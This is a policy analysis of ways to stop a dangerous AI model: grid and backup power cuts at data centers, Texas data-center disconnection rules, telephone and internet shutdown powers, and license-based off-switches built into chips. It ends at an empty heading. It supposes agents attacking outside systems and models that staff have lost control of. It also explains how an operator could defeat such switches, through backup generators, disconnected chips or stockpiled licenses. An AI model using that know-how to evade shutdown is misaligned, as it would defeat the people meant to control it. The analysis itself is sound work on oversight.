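A stop command that runs on a compromised cluster may fail, but no model can run on a chip without electricity. Cutting the power is the obvious last resort when staff have lost control of a model or a company refuses to stop it. Disconnecting a building from the grid is as easy as Vermeer suggests, but designers have spent decades making sure that data centers keep running when they lose grid power.

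### What happens when the grid breaker opens

A large data center draws grid power through a substation, where a circuit breaker can cut the supply in a fraction of a second. Batteries then start supplying the servers almost instantly, the generators receive a start signal, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction", according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in his own name.

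The batteries are part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which carries the load until something else can. Typical figures for each source of backup power are:

| Source | Takes over | Typically lasts | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS batteries | At once | 5 to 15 minutes at full load | Open the UPS output breakers, or switch off each rack's unit |
| Flywheel with a diesel engine | At once | Seconds on the flywheel, then as long as the fuel lasts | Disengage the engine and open the output breaker |
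| Diesel generators | Within about a minute | One to three days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries | Block the automatic start, or shut off the fuel |
| On-site gas turbines | Often running already | As long as the pipeline delivers gas | Shut down the turbines or close the gas valve |

The number of UPS units matters as much as how long they last. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, describes central units of 2 to 5 megawatts (MW) and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. A 1,000 MW campus would need at least 200 of the large units or 250,000 of the small ones. A switch at the building's entrance does not disconnect the batteries inside the racks.

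Diesel generators burn roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site uses about 27,000 liters an hour and needs 1.3 million liters for two days. An authority could turn back the fuel trucks, but the site would keep running until its tanks were empty.

Opening the grid breaker may change very little at a data center that generates its own power. Some AI developers generate power on site because a grid connection can take years. xAI, for example, ran much of its Memphis data center on gas turbines while it waited for more grid power.

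Some AI sites have much less backup power. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Atlanta AI data center has no on-site generators or UPS units for its AI chips, because the local grid is reliable enough. This makes sense for training, since a run that loses power can resume from its last checkpoint. Cutting the grid connection there should stop the chips within moments. Because backup power differs between sites, anyone planning a shutdown needs an up-to-date electrical diagram of each building.

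Stopping the cooling would also stop the chips. Racks of recent AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts each, and without coolant they overheat within about a minute, slow down and then switch themselves off. Air-cooled rooms take several minutes to overheat. Staff should turn the cooling off last, because using it to stop the chips can damage equipment and gives them no control over which machines fail first.

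### The emergency button

Many computer rooms already have a control that cuts the backup power too. The National Electrical Code, which most American states adopt in some form, has an article on information technology rooms that calls for a way to disconnect all the room's electronic equipment and dedicated cooling. The control is often a red button near the exit, called an emergency power-off (EPO). It protects firefighters from being electrocuted by equipment that is still powered by batteries.

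An emergency power-off button cuts power to one room of a data center campus, and many rooms don't have one. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code requires the button only if the designer uses the article's more permissive wiring rules, such as those for cables under a raised floor. Even then, the code makes an exception for critical operations with trained staff on duty at all hours and an approved shutdown procedure.

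Owners have good reason to avoid emergency power-off (EPO) buttons, because pressing one can cause a long outage. In January 2005 someone pressed one, apparently by mistake, in a shared data center in Seattle. LiveJournal, a large blogging service hosted there, was down for about a day while its engineers repaired databases damaged by the sudden loss of power. In April 2007 a disgruntled contractor at the California grid operator broke the glass over an EPO button and pressed it. The power stayed on across the state, but technicians needed about seven hours to restore the computers.

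Operators now usually put a cover, an alarm or a second control on emergency power-off buttons. These safeguards make accidental shutdowns less likely but slow a real emergency stop by a few seconds, which hardly matters when people have taken hours to decide. The greater danger is that no one on the night shift knows what the button disconnects. Someone who expects it to stop the whole building may leave other halls running.

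### A slower and safer order

When staff have half an hour, they can stop the jobs, isolate the network, shut down the servers and then remove the power. As in a reinforcement learning run, they should isolate the network first if agents are already attacking outside systems. Shutting down the servers before removing the power lets them finish writing to disk, which would have spared LiveJournal most of its repairs.

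Cutting the network must not lock out the people doing the shutdown. Data centers can run a separate management network that lets staff control servers when the main network is down. It needs its own credentials, because whoever controls it can also turn the machines back on.

Staff have to block the generators from starting before they open the grid breaker, because otherwise the generators will start and supply power in place of the grid. They can then open the grid breaker, followed by the UPS outputs. They should also check how the servers behave when power returns, since many can boot automatically, and an electrician who restores power to a hall may also restart the model.

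Restoring power can also cause damage. In May 2017 an engineer disconnected the power supply at a British Airways data center, and the airline's parent company said most of the damage came from the uncontrolled way the power was restored. The outage stranded about 75,000 passengers.

An orderly shutdown also preserves evidence. Cutting the power erases whatever the machines hold in working memory, including the state of any agents, so if it is safe to wait, staff should first copy what investigators will need.

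### How power grids cut off customers

For decades, electricity companies have used prearranged plans to disconnect customers in emergencies. Supply and demand on a grid have to balance from second to second. If a large power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 hertz (Hz), or 50 in Europe. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid may go dark. To prevent this, utilities cut off some customers, a practice called load shedding.

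The fastest kind is automatic, taking a fraction of a second and needing nobody's approval. Relays in substations measure the frequency and open the breakers on certain circuits when it drops below a set value. Texas utilities long set theirs to drop 5 percent of demand at 59.3 Hz, another 10 percent at 58.9 and another 10 percent at 58.5. Utilities choose the circuits beforehand and usually leave out those that serve hospitals, emergency services and water systems.

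When a shortage develops more slowly, operators have time to cut power manually. The grid operator orders each utility to drop a share of the total, and the utility rotates the outage among its circuits, ideally so that no one loses power for more than about an hour.

In February 2021 this system barely saved the Texas grid. During a severe winter storm, the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, generators could have begun disconnecting. Operators ordered cuts that reached 20,000 MW. The switches worked, but after setting aside the exempt circuits, the utilities had too few left to rotate the outages among, so some households went without power for days. Some utilities also cut power to gas facilities that supplied the power plants, because the facilities' owners had never registered them as critical and they were missing from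 the exemption list.

For AI, the manual procedure is the better precedent. A relay can cut power without anyone's approval because frequency is a single number that everyone measures the same way, and a low value always means a shortage. No comparable number shows that a model has become dangerous. But an authority can prepare for an AI emergency as utilities do for a shortage, with a standing power to give orders, assigned shares of the cut and a list of customers it must not cut off.

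Load shedding also has a different aim, which is to reduce demand on the grid. A data center that switches to its diesel generators fully meets that aim, even though every model inside is still running.

### The Texas law

Texas wrote the most explicit American rules for disconnecting data centers in Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people called one part of the law a "kill switch" and describes it as letting the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), disconnect large users remotely. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* differs somewhat, requiring ERCOT to ensure that local utilities have a protocol and equipment for disconnecting these customers. The act also gives ERCOT two other ways to reduce their demand.

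| Measure | Who it covers | When it applies | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced cut | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial sites and gas facilities | When utilities are cutting off ordinary customers | Accept the cut; any necessary equipment must be in place before connection |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half their demand | In an energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the services it buys on the market | Run the backup generators or reduce demand |
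| Paid reduction | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Stay at the lower level until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely recall them |

Utility Dive reports that the forced cut also has a threshold of 75 MW, but the clause itself doesn't contain one. It calls for utilities to confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the cut.

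None of the three measures requires a site to stop computing. The backup order lets the operator either run generators or reduce its power use. The forced cut removes the grid supply, but the clause doesn't prevent the site from running on its own power afterwards. The most useful idea for AI is the requirement that a utility install the cut-off equipment before it connects the customer, when the customer still wants the connection and the work disrupts nobody.

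In April 2026 the Texas Secretary of State published the Public Utility Commission of Texas's rule for data centers that share a site with an existing power plant. The rule gives ERCOT 120 days to study each arrangement and the commission another 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. In July the commission approved a data center next to a wind farm. The order requires the site to reduce its demand rapidly in a grid emergency and limits its participation in the paid programs (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*).

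A June rule applies outside emergencies too. Under the new process for connecting sites of 75 MW or more, ERCOT will tell each site how much power it can always have, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). A site that wants more can bring its own generation or agree to follow ERCOT's instructions at all times, including instructions to cut back. Data centers that agree to this have to build either controls that reduce their computing on command or generators that let them keep computing.

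On September 18 the commission adopted general connection standards softer than its March proposal. It dropped a nonrefundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). By then Abbott had paused new data center connections while the state audited a queue of requests for 474,000 MW. Three days later he extended the pause to data center permits, with no fixed end date, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). As a result, few sites are likely to get the new cut-off equipment soon, and the forced-cut clause doesn't cover sites that connected before 2026.

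Elsewhere in the United States, it is still undecided which customers lose power first. PJM, the grid operator for a region from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, proposed that large new electricity users either arrange extra power or risk losing service before others in an emergency. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected this in October 2026 because states and local utilities decide whom to cut off. PJM and five other grid operators have also filed rules on connecting large users. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) notes that the filings include flexible service for customers who can reduce their use, but differ on how often the operators may cut that service.

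### When data centers disconnect themselves

More recently, grid operators have had the opposite problem of data centers disconnecting without warning. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Over 82 seconds, the line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to restore it, and each failed attempt caused another voltage dip. The voltage dipped six times, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. About 1,500 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid.

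NERC found that the data centers' own equipment, not the utility, had disconnected them from the grid and switched them to backup power. Much of that equipment counted voltage dips. It typically moved a site to backup after three dips within a minute, and the site stayed there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then dropped off and stayed off for hours. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and operators had to bring down the voltage, which had risen to 7 percent above normal.

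Each data center worked as its owner intended, and the servers presumably kept running. Grid operators had plenty of experience with losing a power plant, but not with losing that much demand at once.

A similar event in February 2025 involved about 1,500 MW, according to PJM. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* cites NERC's chief engineer, who put it at 1,800 MW. On July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of load disconnected from PJM's grid, its largest such loss so far. After the first 2,970 MW disconnected, the voltage rose, causing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

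The second wave matters for planning an AI shutdown because a sudden power cut at one campus could push neighboring campuses onto backup power without anyone ordering it.

Regulators are now requiring data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that the Texas commission voted unanimously for such rules in July, to avoid cascading outages. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes a commission staff member's warning that the risk grows with each new large computing site. FERC ordered NERC that month to write national standards, with the first due by the end of 2026, though those on staying connected will probably come in 2027.

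### What losing one campus does to the grid

A planned shutdown of a large AI campus has the same effect as one of these accidents, except that someone can warn the grid operator. A simple formula gives the approximate size of the disturbance:

change in frequency = lost demand ÷ frequency response

A grid's frequency response is the number of megawatts needed to move its frequency by 1 Hz, and it is larger on larger grids. The 2024 event implies a value for the eastern grid of 1,500 MW ÷ 0.047 Hz, or about 32,000 MW per Hz. If a 1,000 MW campus there shut down at once, the frequency would rise by 1,000 ÷ 32,000, or about 0.03 Hz, which is hardly noticeable.

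Texas has its own, much smaller grid. The minimum response that NERC has published for it in recent years is about 400 MW per 0.1 Hz. At that minimum, losing the same campus would raise the frequency by 0.25 Hz, to 60.25 Hz. The actual response is usually well above the minimum, so the rise would probably be nearer to 0.1 Hz. ERCOT has estimated in its studies that it can safely absorb a sudden loss of at most about 2,600 MW of demand. One campus is well within that limit, but an order that stopped three in the same second would exceed it.

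The formula gives a rough estimate of where the frequency settles, but the first peak can be higher. It also leaves out voltage, which is a local problem and caused the second wave in Virginia.

Grid operators can easily manage a planned loss of demand if it is gradual. Reducing demand by 1,000 MW over 15 minutes means losing about 67 MW a minute, which generators can follow. Chips that stop computing draw far less power almost immediately, so an engineer who kills every job on a 1,000 MW campus with one command may cause nearly the same jolt to the grid as one who opens the breaker. A shutdown plan should include the grid operator's phone number and a prepared sequence for stopping the halls one by one. If agents are doing serious damage, staff can cut off the network at once and reduce the power gradually afterwards.

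### Other customers in the building

Many data centers rent space to dozens of companies, and cloud companies run thousands of customers' workloads in the same halls, so a power cut can stop much unrelated work.

In March 2021, a fire at the French company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg destroyed one data center and part of another. Two more there were largely undamaged but also went down because the power was off across the site. By one estimate, 3.6 million websites went offline. According to the fire service's report, the burning building had no general electrical cut-off, and shutting off the power took almost three hours.

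A facility can reduce the harm by giving each tenant separate circuits. Many racks have power strips that staff can switch off remotely, so an operator with an accurate record of which racks run the dangerous model could cut power to only those. The largest training clusters often fill whole buildings, so cutting power to the entire building is reasonable there. Inference is harder to separate, because a cloud company may serve a frontier model and a hospital's records from neighboring racks.

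Outsiders seldom know who is using a data center. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, said after the PJM decision that data centers "not serving critical functions" should lose power before ordinary customers. Applying that rule requires knowing which functions each data center serves. PJM's new registry of large users records their locations and will help with planning, but it would also have to list what each site runs before anyone could use it to decide which sites to cut first.

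### Should electricity rules control AI?

An electric utility could cut power to a data center even if the AI developer refused to stop or had lost control of its own systems, because the utility is a separate company. Utilities already carry out emergency orders, and software cannot interfere with a breaker that a technician opens by hand. A campus that uses as much power as a city is also hard to hide, and its owner has to apply for a grid connection long before any model runs there.

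That application gives the state a chance to set conditions. Utilities already ask some customers what their computers are for. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining. A utility could ask for evidence that a frontier AI site has a working shutdown procedure, and a competent agency could check it before the power is turned on, much as a building inspector checks wiring.

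The main practical objection is backup power. After a utility opens its breaker, a typical data center can keep running for a day or more until its diesel runs out, and one with its own gas supply may never stop. Stricter rules would give developers another reason to generate their own power, which would remove the utility's leverage over the sites that matter most. Cloud workloads can also move to other sites, as Google's did during the UK power disruption.

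Senate Bill 6 allows cuts when electricity is short, not when a model is dangerous, so a utility that cut power to stop a model would probably be acting without authority. The employees who would carry out the cut are not qualified to judge the danger, so another body would have to decide, as in the British debate over powers to close data centers. Using the same power for both purposes could also harm the grid, because companies that fear a political cut-off may resist the remote shutoff equipment that grid operators need in a real shortage. That equipment is also a security risk, since an intruder who gained control of it at several campuses could deliberately cause a loss like the one in Virginia.

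There are strong objections to making the utility's breaker the main way to stop a model. It is too blunt, whereas cut-offs built into the chips, if they worked, would stop the right machines. The objections to using the connection agreement to make sites prepare are much weaker. The agreement could require a frontier AI site to keep a current electrical diagram, separate its AI halls from other tenants, and show that its staff can shut those halls down in an agreed order without disturbing the grid. It would also need a term, missing from the Texas act, that applies AI shutdown orders to the site's batteries, generators and turbines as well as its grid supply. Enforcing that term against an unwilling operator would still require inspectors on site, because the utility can't switch off the customer's generators from its control room.

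## Shutdown powers over telephone and internet networks

A telephone company can turn off its own towers and switches within minutes, whereas an electric utility can't switch off a data center's generators. The United States has had a written procedure for cutting mobile service since 2006. Other governments have ordered network operators to disconnect their entire country.

### From the London bombings to SOP 303

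On July 7, 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on the London Underground and a bus. American authorities feared a similar attack in New York and shut off mobile service in four road tunnels there, without warning the phone companies or the public. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), made up of industry executives who advise the president, reviewed the shutdown. Its report, *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, describes disorder in government and industry when people most needed their phones.

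BBC News' *Phone network shutdown over bombs* (2005) reports that on the day of the London attacks, the City of London police, a small force covering the financial district, had mobile service stopped for four hours within a mile of Aldgate station. The force acted on its own, against an agreed procedure, and the much larger Metropolitan Police denied that anyone had closed the network.

NSTAC recommended that the US government "speak with one voice" and send phone companies only decisions it had authenticated. This led to Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which a federal agency approved in March 2006. It covers shutdowns in areas ranging from one tunnel to an entire metropolitan area. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee, or the operations center of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides to cut service and contacts the National Coordinating Center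 for Communications (NCC). The NCC confirms that the request is genuine and asks prepared questions to determine whether the cut is necessary. It then notifies the carriers in the area. When the danger has passed, the NCC starts a similar process to restore service.

It is unclear who makes the final decision. According to NSTAC, the state or DHS official decides, but the NCC would have little reason to question a request it could not refuse. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes a description of the process as "voluntary", so carriers can presumably refuse. But in the redacted text of DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303*, the step at which a request arrives is headed "Order Received", and a carrier would probably feel obliged to comply if DHS called about a bomb.

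The court also wrote, incorrectly, that the London bombers used mobile phones to set off their explosives remotely. They detonated the bombs by hand. The people who bombed trains in Madrid a year earlier did use phones, but as alarm clocks, which need no signal. Cutting the network can stop a bomb triggered by a call, but it would have prevented neither of these attacks, including the London one that officials were responding to when they prepared the procedure. The order against Fable 5 was just as poorly matched to the problem it was meant to address.

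### The BART shutdown

The best-known American shutdown since then was aimed at a protest rather than bombs, and it did not go through SOP 303. On July 3, 2011, a Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) police officer shot and killed Charles Hill at a San Francisco station. Protesters disrupted 96 trains on July 11, by BART's count, and planned another demonstration for August 11. BART said in a letter to its customers that it had learned the protesters would use their phones to coordinate and to report where the police were. It therefore cut mobile service on the platforms of its downtown stations from 4 to 7 p.m.

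BART could do this because it controlled the underground equipment. Mother Jones' *Getting Around BART's Cell Service Shutdown* (2011) cites a report that BART turned off the power. An AT&T representative told the magazine that the carriers had no part in it, while BART says it notified them shortly beforehand. BART first said it had asked the carriers to cut service but changed its account within hours, according to Computerwoche's *Bay Area transit police cut mobile service to thwart protest*. BART also did not notify the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, complained about this in its *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling*.

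Passengers underground could not call 911 on their own phones. BART had stationed more than 120 extra police and staff with radios in the stations and on trains, and it pointed to its courtesy phones and train intercoms as alternatives. It reported no passenger emergencies during those three hours. These substitutes were reasonable for a few stations, but nobody could provide them across a city. The FCC's *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions* (2012) opened an inquiry the following spring, when about 70 percent of all 911 calls came from wireless phones. The FCC asked whether carriers could block everything except 911 calls, but no rule seems to have resulted.

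In *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, Ozer (2011), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, called BART the first known government agency in the country to block mobile service to disrupt a political protest. Four days after the shutdown, demonstrators angry about it disrupted the evening commute, and BART closed several stations.

In December 2011, BART's board adopted a policy that allows cell service cuts only in "extraordinary circumstances". The draft, *Proposed Cell Service Interruption Policy*, called for strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity and the general manager's approval. CBS News reported that the FCC got BART to add a condition that the safety benefits must outweigh the risks. But the draft's examples of extraordinary circumstances include using phones to "substantially disrupt public transit services", which is how BART had described the August protest.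 A general manager could have read that policy as permitting the same shutdown again.

The California Legislature went further in *Government interruption of communications* (2017), which rewrote an earlier requirement for a court order and differs greatly from SOP 303.

| | SOP 303, as published | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A state homeland security adviser or designee, or DHS's operations center | A judge; in an extreme emergency, the agency itself, with a judge to follow |
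| Test | Questions that DHS has not published | Probable cause of unlawful use, an immediate danger, a narrow cut, and ample other ways to communicate |
| Deadline for review | None | In an emergency, the agency applies to the court within 6 hours if possible and 24 at most |
| How it ends | The NCC starts a process to restore service | The court order sets a period or requires an end once the danger has passed; the agency must tell the carrier at once |
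| Emergency calls | No published rule | The agency must state that it has considered the disruption |
| Who can challenge it | No published procedure | Anyone whose service was cut |

If an agency in California wants to cut off service to everyone in an area, it must send the court order, or its signed statement in an emergency, to the governor's emergency office. That office decides whether to ask the federal government to carry out the cut. Even an agency that can cut service itself, as BART did, must now follow this process. BART would probably have failed the law's emergency test too, because it received detailed information about the protest on August 10 and had a day to seek a court order.

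The law also requires every carrier to name a security employee and an alternate to help with these orders, and it protects carriers from lawsuits if they comply in good faith. An AI developer whose contracts promise customers a minimum uptime would want the same protection.

### The court case over secrecy

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked DHS in July 2012 for the text of SOP 303 and the procedure's list of questions. DHS first replied that it could find no such records, and EPIC sued in February 2013. DHS then found the document but released almost none of it. According to EPIC, a trial judge ordered disclosure in November 2013. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in February 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

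DHS argued that a criminal who knew how the NCC verified requests could impersonate an official, and so prevent a shutdown or turn service back on in order to detonate a bomb. The appeals court accepted this argument. It had to decide only whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to endanger someone, and it ruled that DHS didn't have to identify who. It sent the case back for the trial judge to check whether DHS could safely release any parts of the document, and DHS published a somewhat fuller version in July 2015.

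The risk of impersonation doesn't justify keeping the whole procedure secret. Engineers who design locks and ciphers normally assume that an attacker knows how the system works, and keep only the key secret. DHS could likewise have withheld its passwords and phone numbers but published who may ask for a shutdown, what they must show and how service is restored. Without that information, the public can't tell whether the questions would have stopped a request like BART's.

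### The president's wartime powers

The president has a much older power under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The U.S. Code's *War Powers of President* lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. But under the U.S. Code (2010), the president may close "any facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. This wire power lapses six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can end it sooner.

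JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on section 706, describes the powers as available in wartime or a national emergency, which blurs the distinction between radio and wires. Mobile phones use radio, so an ordinary national emergency might be enough to close cell towers but not the cables behind them. Congress wrote the section for telegraphs and broadcasters and extended the power to wires during the Second World War, long before radio and wire traffic shared a network. No one has tested whether the section would cover an AI company's connections or servers.

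In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Critics called this an "internet kill switch". CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern that the powers might include shutting down traffic on private systems. The sponsors answered that section 706 of the Communications Act already gave the president broader authority, and that a more precise power would make the use of that authority less likely. This was a fair point, but it was also a reason to amend section 706, which the bill left in place.

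A Senate committee unanimously approved the bill on June 24 with amendments that, according to EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010), limited the emergency powers and better defined which infrastructure they covered. In his remarks to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Lieberman said that Congress would have to approve any emergency measures lasting longer than 120 days. The full Senate never voted on the bill. In February 2011, weeks after Egypt disconnected itself from the internet, the sponsors tried again with a version that expressly denied the president any power to shut down the internet. That bill also failed. Lieberman spent months denying that his bill was a kill switch, whereas Ted Lieu used the phrase in the title of his.

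### Disconnecting a country

Networks find each other on the internet by announcing which addresses they can deliver traffic to. If an operator withdraws its announcements, the rest of the world has no route to its customers, even though the cables and machines still work.

Five Egyptian operators cut their networks off from the internet shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Renesys, which monitored internet routes, saw Telecom Egypt begin at 12:12 a.m. and the last of the five follow less than 13 minutes later. It inferred from the gaps between the shutdowns that each company had received its own phone call. About nine in ten Egyptian networks became unreachable. Mobile phone companies also suspended service that day, and Vodafone said that Egyptian law required it to comply.

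The cut was fast but incomplete. Noor, a smaller provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Landlines still worked, so some people used old modems to dial internet providers abroad, and Google and Twitter set up phone numbers where callers could leave messages to be published online. The protests grew anyway, perhaps partly because people who could not get news at home went out to look for it. The government restored the internet on February 2, and Mubarak resigned nine days later. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that the shutdown directly cost at least $90 million, or about $18 million a day.

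In Afghanistan, the Taliban government cut the country's fiber-optic internet on September 29, 2025, after shutting it off in several provinces earlier that month in the name of preventing immorality. Most phones also stopped working because mobile calls depended on the same cables. Officials wanted to stop people from watching videos, but the shutdown also cut off ambulances and aid workers and disrupted bank services and flights at Kabul's airport. UN staff, who were still helping earthquake survivors, fell back on radio and a few satellite links. Service returned after about two days.

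### What carries over to AI

Egypt's five operators took 13 minutes to carry out their shutdown orders. Anthropic's API took nearly five hours to close after the government's written order in June 2026, and the first demand had come by telephone. Developers should authenticate both shutdown orders and permission to restart, because a forged order could cut off every customer and forged permission could bring a dangerous model back. They could call back on a number agreed in advance or require a digital signature.

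A single body to verify shutdown orders would help with AI for the same reason it helped with phones. A frontier model may run on several clouds, and each company would otherwise have to check the order itself, possibly against conflicting instructions from different agencies. The NCC already verifies orders for phone companies and now belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director would also carry out Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act. It would make sense for the NCC to authenticate AI orders too. But its staff shouldn't also decide whether a model is dangerous, since checking a request and judging it are already poorly separated in SOP 303.

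Emergency calls are easier to protect in a shutdown than emergency uses of a model because a phone network can recognize a 911 call by its number. A request to a model from a hospital's software may look like any other, so the developer can exempt it only by preparing an allowlist beforehand. A shutdown order could require the developer to keep that list, as the California law requires an agency to consider emergency calls before cutting service. The order should also set a condition or a date for restoring access, because officials have little reason to act quickly once the danger has passed.

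BART and Egypt both used a safety power against people protesting the authorities. An official could use a power to shut down AI to punish a developer for criticizing the government, or to take away a tool that the government's opponents rely on. Public criteria and quick review by a judge make this harder, and they need not delay an urgent stop if the review comes within a day of the stop.

AI developers have less control over their models than phone carriers have over service. A carrier can cut off every customer in range by turning off its towers, but an authenticated order to a developer would not stop a stolen copy of its model running on somebody else's chips. A model shutdown is also harder to verify. Renesys could watch from abroad as Egypt's internet routes disappeared, but nobody can tell from outside whether a model is still running on a private cluster.

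## Cut-offs built into AI chips

Some researchers want to build an off-switch into AI chips to stop models that a shutdown order can't reach. Their main proposal is the operating license, which would let a chip work only while it held a recently issued permission. The issuer could stop the chip by not renewing that permission.

### How an operating license works

The scheme relies on digital signatures. A regulator signs each license with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to produce signatures. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version in which each license is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.

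1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It checks the signature, the chip ID and the serial number, which must be higher than any it has used before. The owner therefore can't use a license twice or share one among thousands of chips.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for another license, and without one it does no more computing.

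A remote "off" command has to reach the chip, so an owner can defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the network. A chip that needs regular license renewals to keep running would stop working after it was disconnected, once its current license expired. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) calls this a deadman's switch and argues that nothing else would work, because nobody can reliably send a signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

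### The longest possible delay

A chip keeps working until its permission runs out, so the size of the licenses sets the longest wait:

longest delay = licenses in hand × cycles per license ÷ clock speed

Petrie's sample license from 2024 allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of recent AI chips, would use that up in 6.8 days. If it held a spare license to avoid interruptions, it could run for almost two weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. An owner who had saved 50 licenses could continue for nearly a year. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licenses only after the chip proves that it has used the old ones.

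A license is therefore a slow way to stop a company that obeys orders, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and is useful mainly against a company that disobeys them.

As with the renewable licenses for models on customers' own machines, shorter license periods reduce the delay before a shutdown takes effect but make accidental shutdowns more likely. The 2025 design assumes licenses lasting days, which would leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device.

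The chip's memory can also limit how short a license's term can be. In the 2024 design, the chip records used licenses by permanently altering tiny fuses, and it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one license per fuse, each license must last at least 18 days if the chip is to work for five years. The 2025 design avoids this limit because the chip generates fresh random numbers and each license is valid for only one of them, so the chip doesn't need to keep a record of old licenses.

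A regulator could stop large training runs sooner by staggering the expiry dates. Suppose 100,000 chips hold 6.8-day licenses that expire at random times. Once renewals ended, a chip would stop about every six seconds, and the run would keep breaking down because chips in a training run wait for each other. The operator could continue the run on the chips with the most time left, but it would have to shrink every day.

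### What exists and what somebody must still build

The best-known proposal is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It calls for a security module on every high-performance data center chip that stops the chip from working unless its license and its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, are up to date. Much of the necessary technology is already in use. iPhones have hardware that prevents people from installing unauthorized apps, and Google uses similar mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

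Petrie's 2025 design would instead spread thousands of "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks licenses independently and also does a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as routing data. Without a license, the block stops doing that work and the chip's results become useless. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

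| Proposal | Exists already | Still to build | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS: security module | Many of the components, in chips from leading companies | Protection against owners who attack the module | 18 months to 4 years |
| Petrie: license by firmware update | Firmware checks and protection against reloading old versions, apparently both on the H100 | The licensing code, and possibly more secure memory | A prototype in 3 months, deployment within a year |
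| Petrie: embedded security blocks | Standard circuits and manufacturing methods | The whole system, inside a new chip | Years |

These estimates come from people who favor the idea. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and says that engineers have barely examined the ones that policy proposals rely on. By CNAS's shortest estimate, leading companies would have finished in mid-2025 if they had started work when its report was published. There is no public sign that any of them began.

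New chips then have to replace old ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and a tenth after 33 months. Including CNAS's development time, reaching a tenth would take about four to seven years.

Many of the old chips would still work, though. At a third of their theoretical speed, 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, in about four months. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips. A firmware update could add licenses to chips already sold, but only if their owners install it. Under the 2024 design, installation could be a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips.

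### Hospitals, banks and lost keys

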